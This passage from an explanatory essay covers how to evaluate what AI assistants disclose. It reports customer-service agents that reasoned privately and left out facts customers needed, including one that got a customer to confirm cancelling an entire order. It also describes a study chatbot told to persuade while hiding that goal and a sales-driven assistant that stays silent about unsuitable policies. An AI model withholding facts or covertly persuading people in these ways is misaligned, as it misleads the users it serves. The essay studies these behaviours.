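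They then ran two studies with a total of 545 new participants, who each classified 20 emails or images. For some participants, the policy controlled when the information appeared. The others could request it. Both groups could receive it for at most 6 or 14 of the 20 items. With images, people were right 80% of the time when the policy controlled the information and 77% when they requested it themselves, a statistically significant difference. With emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, and the difference was not significant.

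These studies had no group without information and no group that always received it, so they can't confirm with new users that selective disclosure works better than never or always disclosing. Instead, they compare letting the assistant choose what to show with letting people ask. The email study gives one reason to let people ask. On the items the policy would have chosen, people followed the prediction 96% of the time when they had requested it and 85% when it appeared unasked. If participants had always followed the predictions the policy showed them, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 82%. People who choose to ask may already be inclined to listen, so asking may not be what made them follow the predictions more often. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a fact has the same effect whether the user requests it or is shown it unasked.

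### Putting missing facts back into failed conversations

An assistant's own successes can also serve as a baseline. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) study customer-service agents, AI systems that answer customers and can change their orders or bookings. In one example, a customer wants to cancel a garden hose that is part of a larger order, but the shop's system can only cancel whole orders. In one conversation, the agent explains this, and the customer decides to keep the order. In another, the agent asks the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning this, and the customer confirms.

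In the second conversation, the agent had a private notepad for reasoning that the customer couldn't see. Making agents use such a notepad before every step often led to worse results. GPT-4.1, for instance, completed 73% of retail tasks without it and 66% with it. Li and colleagues suspected that agents were working things out without telling the customer. They tested this on 214 pairs of conversations, each consisting of a failure with the notepad and a success at the same task without it:

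1. They found the agent's last message before the customer made a decision that led to the first change to an order or booking.
2. They compared this message with the one in the successful conversation and listed the facts it lacked, such as a rule or a correction of the customer's mistake.
3. They rewrote the message to include those facts, and let the conversation continue from there.

They also tried adding words without the missing facts, adding the agent's private notes from the failed conversation, and adding notes from a successful conversation with the notepad. The agents ran on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1.

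| What the researchers added | First change corrected | Whole task rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original failure) | 0% | 0% |
| Extra words | 6.08% | 19.00% |
| Private notes from the failed conversation | 6.50% | 15.42% |
| The missing facts | 11.74% | 20.25% |
| Private notes from a successful conversation | 16.35% | 25.55% |

The table's two baselines lead to very different conclusions. Adding the missing facts rescued a fifth of the tasks that had originally failed. But adding empty words rescued almost as many, probably because language models' responses vary and a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. Compared with adding empty words, adding the missing facts rescued only about 1 percentage point more. In retail conversations with DeepSeek-V3.1, it rescued fewer tasks, 11.64% against 25.93%. The evidence is better for the first change to the order, which adding the missing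 facts corrected almost twice as often as adding empty words did, though many conversations then went wrong later for other reasons.

A successful conversation is a practical standard because it shows what the same kind of agent was able to say. The researchers don't have to define "everything"; they only have to list what one message contained and the other lacked. But the conversation may include facts that had nothing to do with its success and leave out others that would have helped further. GPT-4.1 simulated the customers, and a language model that reads every word may make more use of an added fact than a tired person would.

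Before any conversation began, the researchers also told the agents to mention relevant rules, options and consequences before asking customers to decide. With the notepad, this instruction raised GPT-4o's success rate from 52.32% to 57.58% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 59.19% to 62.63%. This comparison may matter more to a developer than the one with past successes, because the developer could deploy either agent.

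### How people read silence and warnings

The baselines also rest on assumptions about how people react when an adviser says nothing or admits to a conflict of interest. Unravelling, in which sellers end up disclosing everything, happens only if buyers are suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player knew a secret number and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. The first earned more when the guess was higher, and the second when it was more accurate. Players who knew the number tended to reveal it when it was high and hide it when it was low, and many of those guessing weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

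How much this harms a user depends on what they would do by default. If the insurance has a 30% chance of suiting the user, someone who reads nothing into the assistant's silence still declines, which is the right decision if the assistant always proves suitability when it can. If the chance were 70%, the same user would buy without proof, and the seller could stay silent about every unsuitable policy. W would then be 0.7, compared with 1.0 for a suspicious user. An evaluator therefore can't assume that people learn from silence merely because a rational person would.

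Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When these advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The same researchers found similar effects in later experiments. Other researchers did not, including Ismayilov and Potters (2013) in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*.

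To evaluate a rule that makes advisers reveal commissions, we should compare everything that happens with the rule to everything that happens without it. We shouldn't just compare the old advice with the same advice plus a warning, because the rule may change the advice itself.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested warnings about a chatbot while keeping its advice the same. They asked each of 1,500 UK adults for an opinion on one of 60 policy issues, then had them talk to a chatbot that argued for one side. The chatbot ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. One group saw no warning. Another saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, in line with a transparency rule in the EU's AI Act that began to apply in August 2026. A third group saw the label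 and the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No warning | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably had no effect because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Revealing the instructions roughly halved the shift, but a notice about the commission makes no difference to rational insurance users.

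A smaller shift in opinion isn't necessarily an improvement. If the chatbot's facts were accurate and relevant, some of the people who resisted it may have ignored good evidence. The researchers compared participants with each other and with their own earlier opinions, but not with people who had read a balanced account of the issue. Adding such a group could show whether the warning brought people closer to the opinions they would have held with full disclosure or just made them harder to persuade.

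The researchers never told the chatbot which group a participant belonged to, so it couldn't react to the warnings. The result therefore leaves out the kind of exaggeration that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in human advisers. A company that had to publish its instructions might respond by rewriting them or by training its chatbot to be more persuasive.

Participants who saw the instructions also rated the conversation as more manipulative, by about 0.6 points on a 7-point scale, although the chatbot had the same instructions in every group. If manipulation means hidden influence, the people who saw no warning were manipulated most, but they noticed it less. Users' complaints therefore don't reliably show which assistant manipulates them most.

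### What conversation records leave out

Developers have far more records of real conversations than any experimenter could collect, and the users in them have real stakes. These records can reveal lies and invented deadlines, but they contain only what happened. A record may show that a user asked about insurance, heard a recommendation and bought the policy, but not what the user would have done without the recommendation, such as buying the policy anyway, calling a friend or giving up.

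Knowing how the purchase turned out helps only partly. If an evaluator followed up every user of the sales-maximizing insurance assistant, they would find that 70% had made the right decision. That figure alone doesn't show whether the assistant helped them. Comparing them with people who never used it wouldn't be enough either, because people who ask an assistant for advice may be less sure what to do, or more likely to have nobody else to ask.

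Records are also weak evidence of omissions, because identifying an omission requires a baseline. Li and colleagues' method supplies one if there is a successful conversation about the same task. For an assistant with a sponsor, an evaluator could run real questions twice, once with the sponsor's instructions and once without, and look for facts that appear only in the answers given without them. This would show how the sponsor changed what the assistant disclosed. To learn whether the change affected anyone's decision, the evaluator would still have to show both sets of answers to people.

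Finding out what chatbots replace requires other kinds of data. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up a service for a while. Each kind of data has gaps. Browsing data can show that people click on fewer websites when they get an AI summary, but not whether they have stopped calling a friend, and people who report their own habits may misremember them. The alternatives also change as more people use chatbots. A friend who used to answer the phone may now be busy talking to a chatbot, so taking a chatbot away from one person doesn't recreate the alternatives that person had before chatbots were common.
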